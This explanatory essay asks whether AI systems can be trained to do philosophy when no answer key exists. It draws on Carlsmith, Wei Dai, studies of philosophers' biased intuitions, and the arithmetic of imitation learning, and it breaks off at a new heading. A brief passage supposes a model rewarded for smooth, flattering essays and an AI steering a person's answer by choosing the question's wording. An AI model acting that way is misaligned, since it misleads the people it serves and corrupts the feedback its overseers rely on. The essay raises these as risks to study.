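# Training AI systems in philosophy without verifiable answers

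## Why philosophy gives a learning system so little feedback

A large language model is a program that learns from text to answer questions, write prose and work through problems. Developers improve it with feedback, a signal of how good each output was. In arithmetic or programming, a computer can produce this signal automatically by comparing an answer with a known solution, or by running code to see whether it works. This is seldom possible in philosophy, because nobody has a list of correct answers to questions about right and wrong, free will or consciousness, and people who have studied these questions all their lives still disagree.

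Feedback poverty means that a learner in a subject seldom or never finds out whether an answer was right. Researchers disagree about how much it will hold AI systems back in philosophy. Some expect philosophical skill (the ability to find, build, criticise and weigh arguments, as distinct from holding any particular view) to fall behind skill in mathematics, science and programming. Others expect it to come with general intelligence, or think that developers can find substitutes for the missing answers. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that the disagreement matters in practice. Philosophers ask how concepts that work well enough in familiar cases, such as honesty or knowledge, apply to strange ones. AI systems will constantly meet strange cases in a world that AI has changed, and sometimes they will be unable to ask a person.

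### Three stages of training

Developers ordinarily train a language model in three stages, and each needs a different kind of feedback.

Training begins with imitation learning. The model is given the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next, so it is close to zero when the model was nearly certain of that word and grows as the probability falls. Any text can provide this feedback, and nobody has to judge whether the text is good.

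Developers next tune the language model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. This stage needs people who can tell a better answer from a worse one.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes many attempts at a problem and a program checks each outcome, for example against a known solution. Training then makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. This works only where there is ground truth, an answer known to be correct regardless of what the learner or rater thinks. *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a 2025 podcast interview with the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, gives the reason for adding this stage. Pairwise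 human feedback had brought the models' outputs closer to what people wanted, but it did not necessarily make the models better at hard problems. People are rather bad judges of which answer is better and tend, for instance, to favour the longer one.

Two questions show where feedback becomes scarce. The first is how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. There are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both, so the answer is 1,000 − 333 − 200 + 66 = 533. Anyone who forgets to add back the 66 gets 467. The second question, one of Carlsmith's examples, is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments.

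During imitation, the model sees many worked solutions to counting problems, and most of them agree because the correct method gives everyone the same number. Learning to predict these solutions therefore teaches the model much of the method. Writing about experiments on pigs, however, includes animal-rights tracts, defences of medical research and many student essays. After the words "such experiments are", some of these texts continue with "wrong" and others with "justified". The model still receives feedback at every word, but only about what a particular author wrote next.

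At the preference stage, a rater who does the sum will choose 533 over 467, however well the wrong answer is written. A tired rater may choose wrongly, but will concede when a colleague points out the missing 66. In the pig example, the rater chooses between an answer that the experiments are permissible and an answer that they are wrong. The rater may choose one because its argument is stronger, because it matches a view they already held, or because it sounds more considerate. Developers have no way to check later which of these reasons decided the choice.

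The two questions differ completely at the third stage. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at the counting problem and five end in 533. The program gives those five a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0, and it can do the same for a million other problems overnight. For the question about the pigs, the program has no answer to compare the attempts with. A developer could enter "no" in the answer key and training would run normally, but the model would be learning to agree with the developer.

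Philosophy loses a lot by missing this stage. James Tillman, writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026), thinks that training long chains of reasoning on verifiable rewards has probably sped up general AI progress. Tillman also discusses models that keep improving when they spend far more computation on a task than they ever spent on one in training, and expects this to work best in fields such as mathematics, where partial progress is easy to recognise. If so, philosophy is at a disadvantage both during training and when someone gives the finished model a week to work on a problem.

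### What makes a question conceptual

The pigs stand for a large class of questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has, roughly, two properties:

1. There is no realistically accessible ground truth, and no widely accepted methodology for resolving the question.
2. People can nevertheless make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

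Philosophers don't agree on what would settle most questions in their field, including those about ethics, free will and consciousness. This sets philosophy apart from mathematics, where there is agreement on what would settle even a very hard problem, and from questions such as whether a certain chemical causes cancer, which can be settled with laboratory work and time.

The definition leaves open whether conceptual questions have true answers. It requires only that nobody can access the answer in a way that would let them grade a test. The second property excludes questions that nobody can answer and that debate won't help us estimate much better, such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died.

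Many subjects mix the two kinds of question. In voting theory, a proof can settle whether a list of requirements contradicts itself, but which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question. The ethics of animal experiments also has factual parts, such as whether the experiments lead to treatments and what pigs can feel (though this is partly conceptual). A computer can also check whether a formally stated argument is valid. A training program can therefore get reliable feedback on some philosophical work, but generally not on whether a premise is plausible or an objection matters.

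### Late feedback and no feedback

People in some other fields also work without a quick check on their answers. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean any research that experiments and formal methods cannot easily evaluate, which is broader than what Cooper and colleagues mean by "conceptual question". He includes forecasting the long-run future, political argument, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a new AI system will not cause a disaster. In 2025 nobody could easily score *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI progress over the following years. The only way to test an argument that some future model will not kill everyone is to build the model and observe what it does.

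But in these fields the evidence is only delayed, and developers can work around the delay. They can grade short-range forecasts or forecasts made long ago, and they can check how safety cases held up for systems whose failure would have done little harm. A model that learns good habits on these substitutes has some chance of carrying them over to the cases that matter, because the problems are of the same kind.

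Carlsmith thinks that philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets empirical feedback of this kind. One can record how opinion shifts over the centuries and where it settles, but that doesn't show whether it settled in the right place. For this reason, he tentatively suspects that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual work. His remark, made for another purpose, that people probably get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life goes on supports this suspicion. When bad engineering makes a bridge collapse, engineers learn from it, but a society can live with a bad theory of personal identity indefinitely without any such failure to learn from.

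Not everyone agrees that philosophy lacks feedback. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a 2023 essay by Wei Dai, argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so good philosophy needs feedback loops too. The commenter recommended building companies and institutions, and reported having become much less confused by doing so. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had clarified this way, and the commenter's answer mentioned practical decision-making and a better understanding of one's own values. Those are real gains, and a developer could perhaps give an AI system something similar by letting it act and fail. It is less clear how running a company would help answer the question about the pigs.

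### From missing answers to weak philosophy

The worry about AI and philosophy, put as an argument, has six steps:

1. Training improves an ability reliably only as far as its signal separates better outputs from worse ones.
2. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks supply such a signal cheaply and in huge quantities.
3. Philosophical questions have no accessible ground truth and no agreed method, so nobody can write the equivalent check.
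4. The signals that remain are human writing and human judgment. Good examples are scarce, expert judgment is slow and expensive, and both record what people wrote or liked, which is an uncertain guide to good reasoning.
5. Ordinary training will therefore improve philosophical skill more slowly than it improves skill in checkable subjects.
6. Unless developers make a special effort, then, AI systems will be comparatively weak at philosophy by the time they are strong at nearly everything else.

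The conclusion is about a gap between abilities. It could be true even if AI systems get better at philosophy every year, and even if they become better at it than people.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues against the move to step 5. The blogger points out that evolution did not reward our ancestors for true beliefs about the nature of time. It selected for reproduction, which favoured general intelligence, and philosophical ability came along with that. Yet people seem to know various things that nobody can verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with the appearance of great age. Developers can aim at philosophical skill on purpose, so they ought to do at least as well as evolution did without aiming at it. The blogger gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover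 the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't give a date.

The comparison with evolution shows that philosophical skill can arise without feedback on philosophy, but it is a weaker objection to step 6. Humans worked out the structure of the atom in a few decades but are still arguing about free will after more than two thousand years, which looks much like the gap the argument predicts. Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that general intelligence might only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent, in which case a system with bad starting points would stay wrong.

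### Wei Dai's statement of the problem

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptocurrency, has pressed this worry longest. Dai studies metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophy is and how it makes progress. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (February 2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering, and calls it in a sense the opposite of mathematics. A proof settles a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes, whereas a philosophical argument can draw a counterargument, then a reply to that, and possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough.

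Dai borrows a model of computation from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary program prints its answer and halts. Schmidhuber's generalised machine can revise what it has printed, and it solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its final output is correct. An observer never knows whether it has made its last change. If philosophy works like this, even a tradition that will eventually reach the truth gives no sign when it has done so, and a learner who copies the tradition's current views may be copying views that the tradition will later reject.

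The same essay divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- proposing new ideas and arguments
- evaluating the ones already on the table
- changing, in response to past arguments, some inner state that governs how one does the other two

Machine learning might be able to imitate the evaluating fairly well, and developers could then have a computer search for the arguments that score best. Dai thinks this plan might work but sees no way to be confident that it will, because it leaves out the other two activities. There are too few recorded examples of people having new philosophical ideas to learn from, and the text doesn't record the inner state at all. A commenter suggested testing successive models against one another and against human reasoning held out of the training data. Dai replied that the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has yet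 thought to test.

Language models improved greatly over the next few years, and Dai restated the problem in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024) by comparing philosophy to drawing hands. Image generators of that period could produce a convincing face but still draw a hand with six fingers, because their ability to draw hands lagged far behind their other abilities. Dai listed what made hands difficult and what made the problem fixable, then asked which of these factors also applied to philosophy.

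| | Hands in images | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training examples are scarce | yes | yes |
| Much of the available data is unhelpful | yes | yes |
| The subject is a small share of all the data | yes | yes |
| People can quickly make more good examples | yes | no |
| People understand the underlying principles | yes | no |
| People easily recognise success and failure | yes | no |

Image generators have since become much better at drawing hands, as one would expect from the lower half of the table. Dai calls the analogy crude, and it proves nothing about language models, but it helps distinguish a shortage of good data from the difficulty of recognizing good data. Money can fix the shortage in most fields, but people buying philosophical data would have trouble telling whether it was good.

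That trouble also affects everyone who uses the system. Dai added in the discussion that almost nobody then trusted AI systems to do philosophy. Dai feared what would happen if the systems appeared to improve more than they had. This concern has become more pressing as the systems have improved. Bentham's Bulldog now rates their answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students.

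By 2026 the question was whether AI systems' progress in philosophy would keep pace with their progress elsewhere. In a January reply to Carlsmith's essay, Dai doubted that existing or foreseeable tools could overcome slow, costly feedback and the lack of any ultimately trustworthy grounding. Dai also asked what would happen if AI systems overtook people in most areas while their philosophy lagged or went wrong, since by then it might be too late to stop. Later that year, Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai for Forethought. Their topics included whether leading systems' philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind their coding, mathematics and science.

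Such a lag would be surprising if the philosopher Timothy Williamson is right about his subject. He holds that philosophy is one more science, no further from the other sciences than they are from one another, and that it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) argues that, on this view, AI systems that can automate the natural and formal sciences should also be able to automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems in parallel. Its author wanted the view to have a hearing but still thinks Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter on the essay noted that logic and set theory give a rough formal account of mathematics, and that there are formal accounts of scientific inference as well, but nothing remotely like them for philosophy.

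However, step 3 of the argument could still stand even if Williamson is right about method. Mathematicians and philosophers both work from the armchair, by reasoning about cases and principles. But reinforcement learning in mathematics depends on being able to check the result, and philosophy can share the method without having such a check.

### Being able to do good philosophy and being disposed to do it

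An AI system might write poor philosophy because it can do no better, or because training has taught it to produce something else. Carlsmith distinguishes these as problems of capability and disposition. Capability means being good enough at human-like philosophy, his term for the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, and disposition means actually reasoning that way when the occasion arises.

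He expects capability to arrive eventually. A system that outdoes people at everything will, by definition, outdo them at this, and it will be able to work out how they would extend their ethics to a case they have never seen. His main concern is disposition, where he thinks the lack of feedback does the most damage. Suppose a model can write a searching essay about the pigs, but also a smooth one that avoids the difficulties and leaves the reader feeling clever. If raters cannot tell the two apart, both get the same reward, and the model may never show its skill at the searching kind.

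Cooper and colleagues have a little evidence that a model can be capable of good philosophical reasoning but not disposed to do it. They point out that training text presumably contains both good and bad conceptual reasoning, so a more powerful model may have philosophical ability that takes some effort to draw out. When they asked models to judge philosophical critiques, a typical failure was a wrong verdict after very little thought. Showing the models a few examples first made them reason much more thoroughly, which removed some of the failures. Those failures seem to come from disposition, but the remaining ones could come from either disposition or a lack of ability.

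Dai is less willing to take capability for granted, and warned in the reply to Carlsmith that AI systems might not learn every important part of human philosophy in time, even if they look competent on the surface. Carlsmith partly agrees, because people will want philosophical help from systems well short of superintelligence, and how much effort developers put into teaching those systems philosophy could matter a good deal. So weak feedback threatens disposition at every level of ability, and capability at least until AI systems surpass people generally.

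Carlsmith describes a further difficulty for very capable systems, in which feedback is easy to get but worthless. Suppose an AI system has to judge whether a way of talking to someone counts as manipulation. It could ask the person, but it may be able to predict that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no, in which case it chooses the answer by choosing the wording.

### If some questions have no correct answer

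Nobody can look up the right answer to a philosophical question, and some questions may not have one. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible for ethics and suspects it is also true of some questions in other parts of philosophy, such as whether an old concept still applies after science has changed our picture of the world. The answer may depend on whether people happen to keep using the concept.

Training would then need to aim for reasoning that people would endorse on reflection, because truth is no longer available as a target. This is why Carlsmith says "human-like" rather than "good" or "correct". He suggests that teaching this kind of reasoning may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching science.

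Feedback is still hard to get if moral truth consists in what we would value under certain idealised conditions. Bentham's Bulldog argues roughly that an AI system can then find out what we would value, and that this much is verifiable. In practice, nobody has observed those conditions. A rater can report what she thinks of an argument now, but the target is what she would think after more reflection than anyone has ever carried out. A developer who trains on her current opinion is still using a proxy, although the target is at least a fact about the rater.

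It is also unclear whose reflection should count. Carlsmith accepts that different people might reach different conclusions through reflection, and he leaves the choice among them open. Dai sees two options at present: impose one philosophical tradition on the rest of humanity, or have AI systems somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, perhaps as a compromise. Dai finds neither acceptable. In the discussion under the essay on hands, Dai admitted to having no solution if nobody works out metaphilosophy in time, and guessed that AI developers would then filter the training data according to their own taste in philosophy.

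## How people learn philosophy without an answer key

Human philosophers also get little feedback on their work, so they offer a good test of the idea that an ability improves only as far as some signal distinguishes better work from worse. If people become expert philosophers without such a signal, perhaps an AI system can too. Psychologists know a good deal about how experience turns into skill in other professions, and philosophers have argued since about 2010 over what those findings mean for philosophy.

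### The conditions for expert intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had spent one studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders. By intuition they mean a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. They treat it as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory. They ended up agreeing on two conditions:

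1. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. The person must have a real chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the regularity condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Long-range political forecasters don't meet it either. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers.

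People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients and made his own predictions come true.

People also can't tell by introspection whether their intuition is any good. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure that he understood each candidate for officer training, and he still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. Confidence often depends on how well pieces of information fit together, whatever their quality. This should worry philosophers, who spend much of their time making their views fit together.

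A profession may meet the conditions in only some of its tasks. Auditors, for example, may be expert on hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical. Philosophers may likewise get feedback in only some parts of their training, so each part needs to be assessed separately.

### What a philosophy student gets corrected on

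Suppose a student writes that if pigs could think about their own future, it would be wrong to experiment on them, but they can't, so it's permissible. A tutor can reply that the conclusion doesn't follow, since the experiments might be wrong for some other reason. If the student isn't convinced, the tutor can offer a parallel argument: if Rex were a cat, Rex would be an animal; Rex is not a cat; therefore Rex is not an animal. But Rex is a dog, so the reasoning must be faulty. This feedback is quick and clear, and the lesson applies to any argument with the same pattern.

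The tutor can also ask what "think about their own future" means and point out that newborn babies cannot do it either, an objection that anyone who has read the literature on animals would have expected. A student who gets this kind of response every week for several years will learn to write clearly and to anticipate the standard objections.

A student might repair all of this and still conclude that the experiments are permissible. The tutor may think this is wrong, but has no equivalent of the blood test to check it. There is no such test for verdicts on imaginary cases either, which philosophers use as evidence for and against their theories. A student finds out whether teachers and classmates share a verdict, and probably grows more confident in it if they do. Their agreement could be like the confirmation on the physician's ward, which came from the person with the hunch.

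Working philosophers describe their own feedback in similar terms. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers at American universities. The philosophers relied heavily on conversation with colleagues to test whether an idea was coherent and to find connections to other problems. These conversations also made them justify things they had taken for granted, and some rehearsed both sides in their heads. *Forming Impressions*, a series of blog posts on expertise in perception and intuition, describes much of philosophy as philosophers talking one another into what they consider better intuitions. This kind of correction needs no answer key or recognised authority, but a persuasive colleague can also talk someone into a worse intuition.

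Philosophers do seem to be better than other people at some of the skills that get corrected. One common measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short sums that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. *One Way To Do Philosophy*, a blog post, discusses a sample of 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training did up to three times better on such tests than those without. Another study found that philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups, including schoolteachers.

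It is harder to say how much of this the training causes. People who enjoy catching their own mistakes may be more likely to study philosophy. In one study, forty hours of lectures on formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known puzzle about testing conditional rules.

### The dispute over expert judgment of cases

Verdicts on cases have caused the most argument. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Their belief about the time is true, and they have good reason to hold it, but most people say that they don't know the time. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier used similar cases to argue against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers think he succeeded.

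In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began giving thought experiments like the trolley problem to ordinary people. They found that people's verdicts could shift with things that should make no difference, such as the order of the cases. Defenders of using thought experiments in philosophy, including Timothy Williamson, replied that the people in these studies were mostly undergraduates, and that untrained people's inconsistent verdicts are no more reason to doubt philosophy than their mistaken hunches about motion are to doubt physics. This argument became known as the expertise defence.

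In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and colleagues (2010) pointed out that the defence depends on the factual claim that philosophical training protects people from these particular mistakes. They considered three forms the expertise might take: better-organised concepts, mastery of established theories, and practical know-how in handling hypothetical situations. They concluded that none of the three gives good reason to believe the claim. People are also poor at guessing who will become expert under what circumstances, so philosophers' feeling that they are experts isn't enough to support it.

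Steve Clarke later turned the point into an argument. Wherever researchers have found accurate professional intuitions, the professionals had clear, reliable and timely feedback. Philosophers get no such feedback on their intuitions, so their intuitions are very unlikely to have become accurate. The worry about training AI in philosophy is similar.

Theodore Bach (2019), in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, gives three replies:

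- The evidence comes mostly from people who predict events, intervene in them or sort things into ready-made categories. A philosopher with a theory of knowledge is doing something else, which is closer to working out what the categories should be.
- Many of the studies found that experts did worse than simple statistical formulas. Experts can lose to a formula and still beat novices, and the dispute is about novices.
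- Some skills seem to grow without direct feedback. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but the particular features that the same doctors recorded from the biopsies did, once a statistical model combined them.

The Hodgkin's study is the most interesting of these, because knowing what to look for is a large part of philosophical skill. But the researchers discovered that the doctors had this skill only by comparing their notes with when the patients died. A philosopher may be just as good at picking out what matters in a problem, but there is no similar record to compare their judgments with. Bach suggests that philosophers can look instead at whether a theory is coherent, simple and able to unify many facts. Those virtues help them find the truth only if true theories tend to have them, and whether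 they do is itself a conceptual question.

### Order and framing effects among professional philosophers

Psychologists can test the expertise defence without knowing the right verdicts. If training protects philosophers from irrelevant influences, changing the order or wording of cases should affect their verdicts less than other people's.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, in which someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves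 a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into it.

The order mattered a good deal. Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after one of the others, crossing the neutral point of the scale. Among participants who saw Push and Switch, 24% rated the two actions as morally equal when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. The study was large enough to detect quite small differences, but it found no sign that philosophers were less affected than the other academics.

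The wording experiment followed a famous design by Amos Tversky and Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. The average number saved is 200 either way, because a quarter of 800 is 200. Some participants read about how many people would be saved and others about how many would die, while a parallel story replaced the disease with a nuclear accident. In whichever story they saw first, the participants chose the risky programme at these rates:

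| | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether reflection or expertise reduced the effects. They told half the participants to reflect, to think of arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions and descriptions of the case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long to answer, but the effects were no smaller. The order effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew such cases, claimed expertise on them, or said that their opinions had been stable beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases as equal when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift among other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the comparison included only 99 specialists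 and the difference between the groups could be chance.

The results for general principles were less consistent. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers later accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. This time it did not, with 59% accepting the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other. Philosophers' general views may be more stable than their verdicts on cases, but the kind of trolley case they had read did influence their answers about another principle, on harming people face to face.

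The results of a later experiment were more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, rewording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference could have been due to chance. In one case, making a loud noise would divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more with making the noise when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant effect. When Schwitzgebel asked how secure the philosophers' advantage was, Wiegmann replied that the shark result would no longer be significant after correcting for testing several effects, but that he would still bet on it.

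Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, doubts an earlier report that a smell of disinfectant swayed philosophers' moral judgments, because experiments of that kind have generally failed to hold up. The evidence for the order and framing effects is stronger.

### How much the experiments prove

People can be swayed by irrelevant influences and still be far better than beginners. Bach notes that chess masters often abandon the correct solution to a problem when they have just seen an unrelated one, but nobody concludes from this that they know no more about chess than novices. Philosophers might likewise be right much more often than other people, even though the order in which cases are presented sways their judgments.

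Horvath agrees about chess but thinks philosophy is quite different. A typical international master loses to an average club player in about 0.6% of games. If philosophers had that kind of mastery, we would expect their verdicts to differ greatly from everyone else's, but they mostly don't. On a well-known puzzle about whom a name refers to, 83.9% of philosophers of language gave the answer most of their field favours, as did 76.9% of laypeople. Philosophers also don't behave as if they had masters among them. Students don't usually defer to a famous philosopher's feeling about a case the way chess amateurs defer to a grandmaster's feeling about a position.

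This is good evidence that training does little to change verdicts, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are bad. Everyone uses the concept of knowledge every day, and perhaps laypeople and philosophers agree about stopped clocks because both are right. Some philosophers also deny that their field relies on bare intuition, saying that good authors argue for their verdicts. Horvath finds this persuasive enough to recommend that philosophers always do so. If he is right, the more important skill is arguing for a verdict, which tutors and colleagues can partly correct.

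This difference matters when training an AI system on expert judgment. Philosophers learn to recognize a gap in an argument through years of correction, but their judgment that pushing the hiker is worse than pulling the switch may depend on which case they considered first.

### Things people know and cannot check

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog takes a more hopeful view of the human record, pointing out that people know many things nobody could verify. For example, we know that stars still exist after moving beyond the edge of the visible universe, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago, made some soup and vanished. Philosophers have also learned less obvious things, such as that logical positivism is false, though serious people once believed it. Evolution never selected for such knowledge, so it presumably came from a more general ability, which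 developers could plausibly give to a machine.

De Cruz offers some support for this picture of the mind in *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*. She argues that many philosophical intuitions come from spontaneous processes that develop early in life and also serve other purposes, and that practised skill builds on these processes. If so, philosophy uses abilities that people would have without studying it.

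Perhaps people know philosophical truths only because those truths are about people. If moral facts are facts about what we would value on reflection, it makes sense that we have some access to them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies that this cannot explain knowledge about the nature of time or the existence of God, neither of which depends on anyone's attitudes. Some philosophical abilities may also require consciousness, and a system that has never felt pain may be unable to see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AI systems will pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that if this isn't enough, people could build conscious systems.

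Disagreement is a more serious difficulty. If philosophers divide evenly among four incompatible answers to a question, at least three-quarters of them are wrong, however able they are. A machine that copied their ability perfectly would be no more likely to be right. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophers are very far from agreeing on the hardest questions and expects the same of AI systems, even if they argue better than the best human philosophers. Philosophers can disagree on open questions and still know the answers to settled ones, so disagreement doesn't refute the argument, but it does limit what copying human ability would achieve.

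One problem with the examples is that the clear ones are easy. Nobody can check on the vanished leprechaun, but people have checked many similar things, and a leprechaun has never turned out to be the explanation for soup. Astronomers have likewise tested their physics on stars they can see. In both cases, people apply a well-tested way of thinking slightly beyond what they can test. The question about the pigs has no comparable tested case, or at least nobody agrees on what it would be.

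The harder examples are open to dispute. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? The blogger says one third, but many philosophers say one half. The blogger invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example, but a sceptic could fairly reply that Kahneman and Klein warn about exactly this feeling of being sure of a disputed answer.

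Logical positivism is a better example than either of these. Its central claim was, roughly, that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or observation could verify it. Critics pointed out that the claim itself meets neither condition. Bentham's Bulldog also mentions average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, a world where everyone is in agony gets better if one adds people in slightly milder agony. Here philosophers seem to have learned something difficult without an answer key. They learned from an objection that a theory fails. People do correct one another this way, but they have a much poorer record of agreeing on which theory is right.

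The remaining hope is that developers can outdo evolution by aiming at philosophical competence directly. But to do that they need some way to measure it, and the lack of a measure was the original problem. The essay's proposals, a succession of AI judges and a contest between reasoning methods on checkable questions, are meant to supply one. Even without a measure, we know the ability can exist because human philosophers have it. They have also left a large written record for a machine to copy, though it would copy whatever they got wrong as well.

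## What imitation learns from a divided literature

What a model learns by imitating authors who contradict one another follows from the arithmetic of the training penalty.

### What the penalty rewards

Take a point in a text where the author could go on in several ways. Let p(y) be the share of the training text that continues with y after this context, and let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The penalty each time is −log q(y), so the average penalty, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss, is

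L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. To find the model with the lowest loss, compare any q with a model whose probabilities equal p:

L(p) − L(q) = Σ p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The logarithm of a positive number t is at most t − 1, and equals it only when t is 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which is 0 because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. So the model that matches the proportions in the text has a lower loss than any other model.

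Suppose that after the words "medical experiments on pigs are", 60% of texts continue with "wrong" and 40% with "justified". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.67, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "wrong" 99% and "justified" 1% has an average loss of 1.85, because its loss is high whenever the text continues with "justified". Its average loss would be the same if the experiments really were wrong, because the loss depends only on what people wrote. Real models have limited size and data and never match the proportions perfectly, but training pushes them toward those proportions.

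### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Someone with an excellent record of predicting people's choices shows you two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if they expected you to take both.

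If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box go home with $990,000 on average, and people who take both go home with $11,000. That is the case for taking one box. The case for taking both is that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and either way you will be $1,000 richer if you take the transparent box as well. Two-boxers know that one-boxers usually end up with more money, but they say the predictor rewards irrational people, so running the experiment would not change their minds.

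In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, professional philosophers gave their views on 100 questions, including Newcomb's problem. Of the 1,071 who knew the problem and answered, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39% towards taking both, according to the online post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. The other 30% were undecided or gave some other answer.

Now imagine a perfect imitator whose training text contains exactly one answer from each of these philosophers. Its answers depend on how someone uses it:

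| Use of the imitator | One box | Two boxes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers, no context | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Sampling after a paragraph in a two-boxer's voice | 7% | 86% | 7% |
| Taking the likeliest answer, no context | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With no context, the imitator gives answers in the same proportions as the survey. For the second row, suppose the prompt begins with a paragraph insisting that nothing you do now can change what is in the box, and that two-boxers write such paragraphs ten times as often as everyone else. The weights of 31, 39 and 30 become 31, 390 and 30, so the imitator chooses two-boxing about 86% of the time. A paragraph in a one-boxer's voice would push the answers the other way, so the imitator has no view that stays fixed when the voice changes.

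The third row depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model samples each continuation in proportion to its probability. Near 0, it picks the most likely continuation every time. Although 61% of the philosophers did not choose "two boxes", a user who asked a thousand times at that setting would get that answer every time, and might suppose that philosophers agree or that the model had worked out the answer.

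### Counting words instead of philosophers

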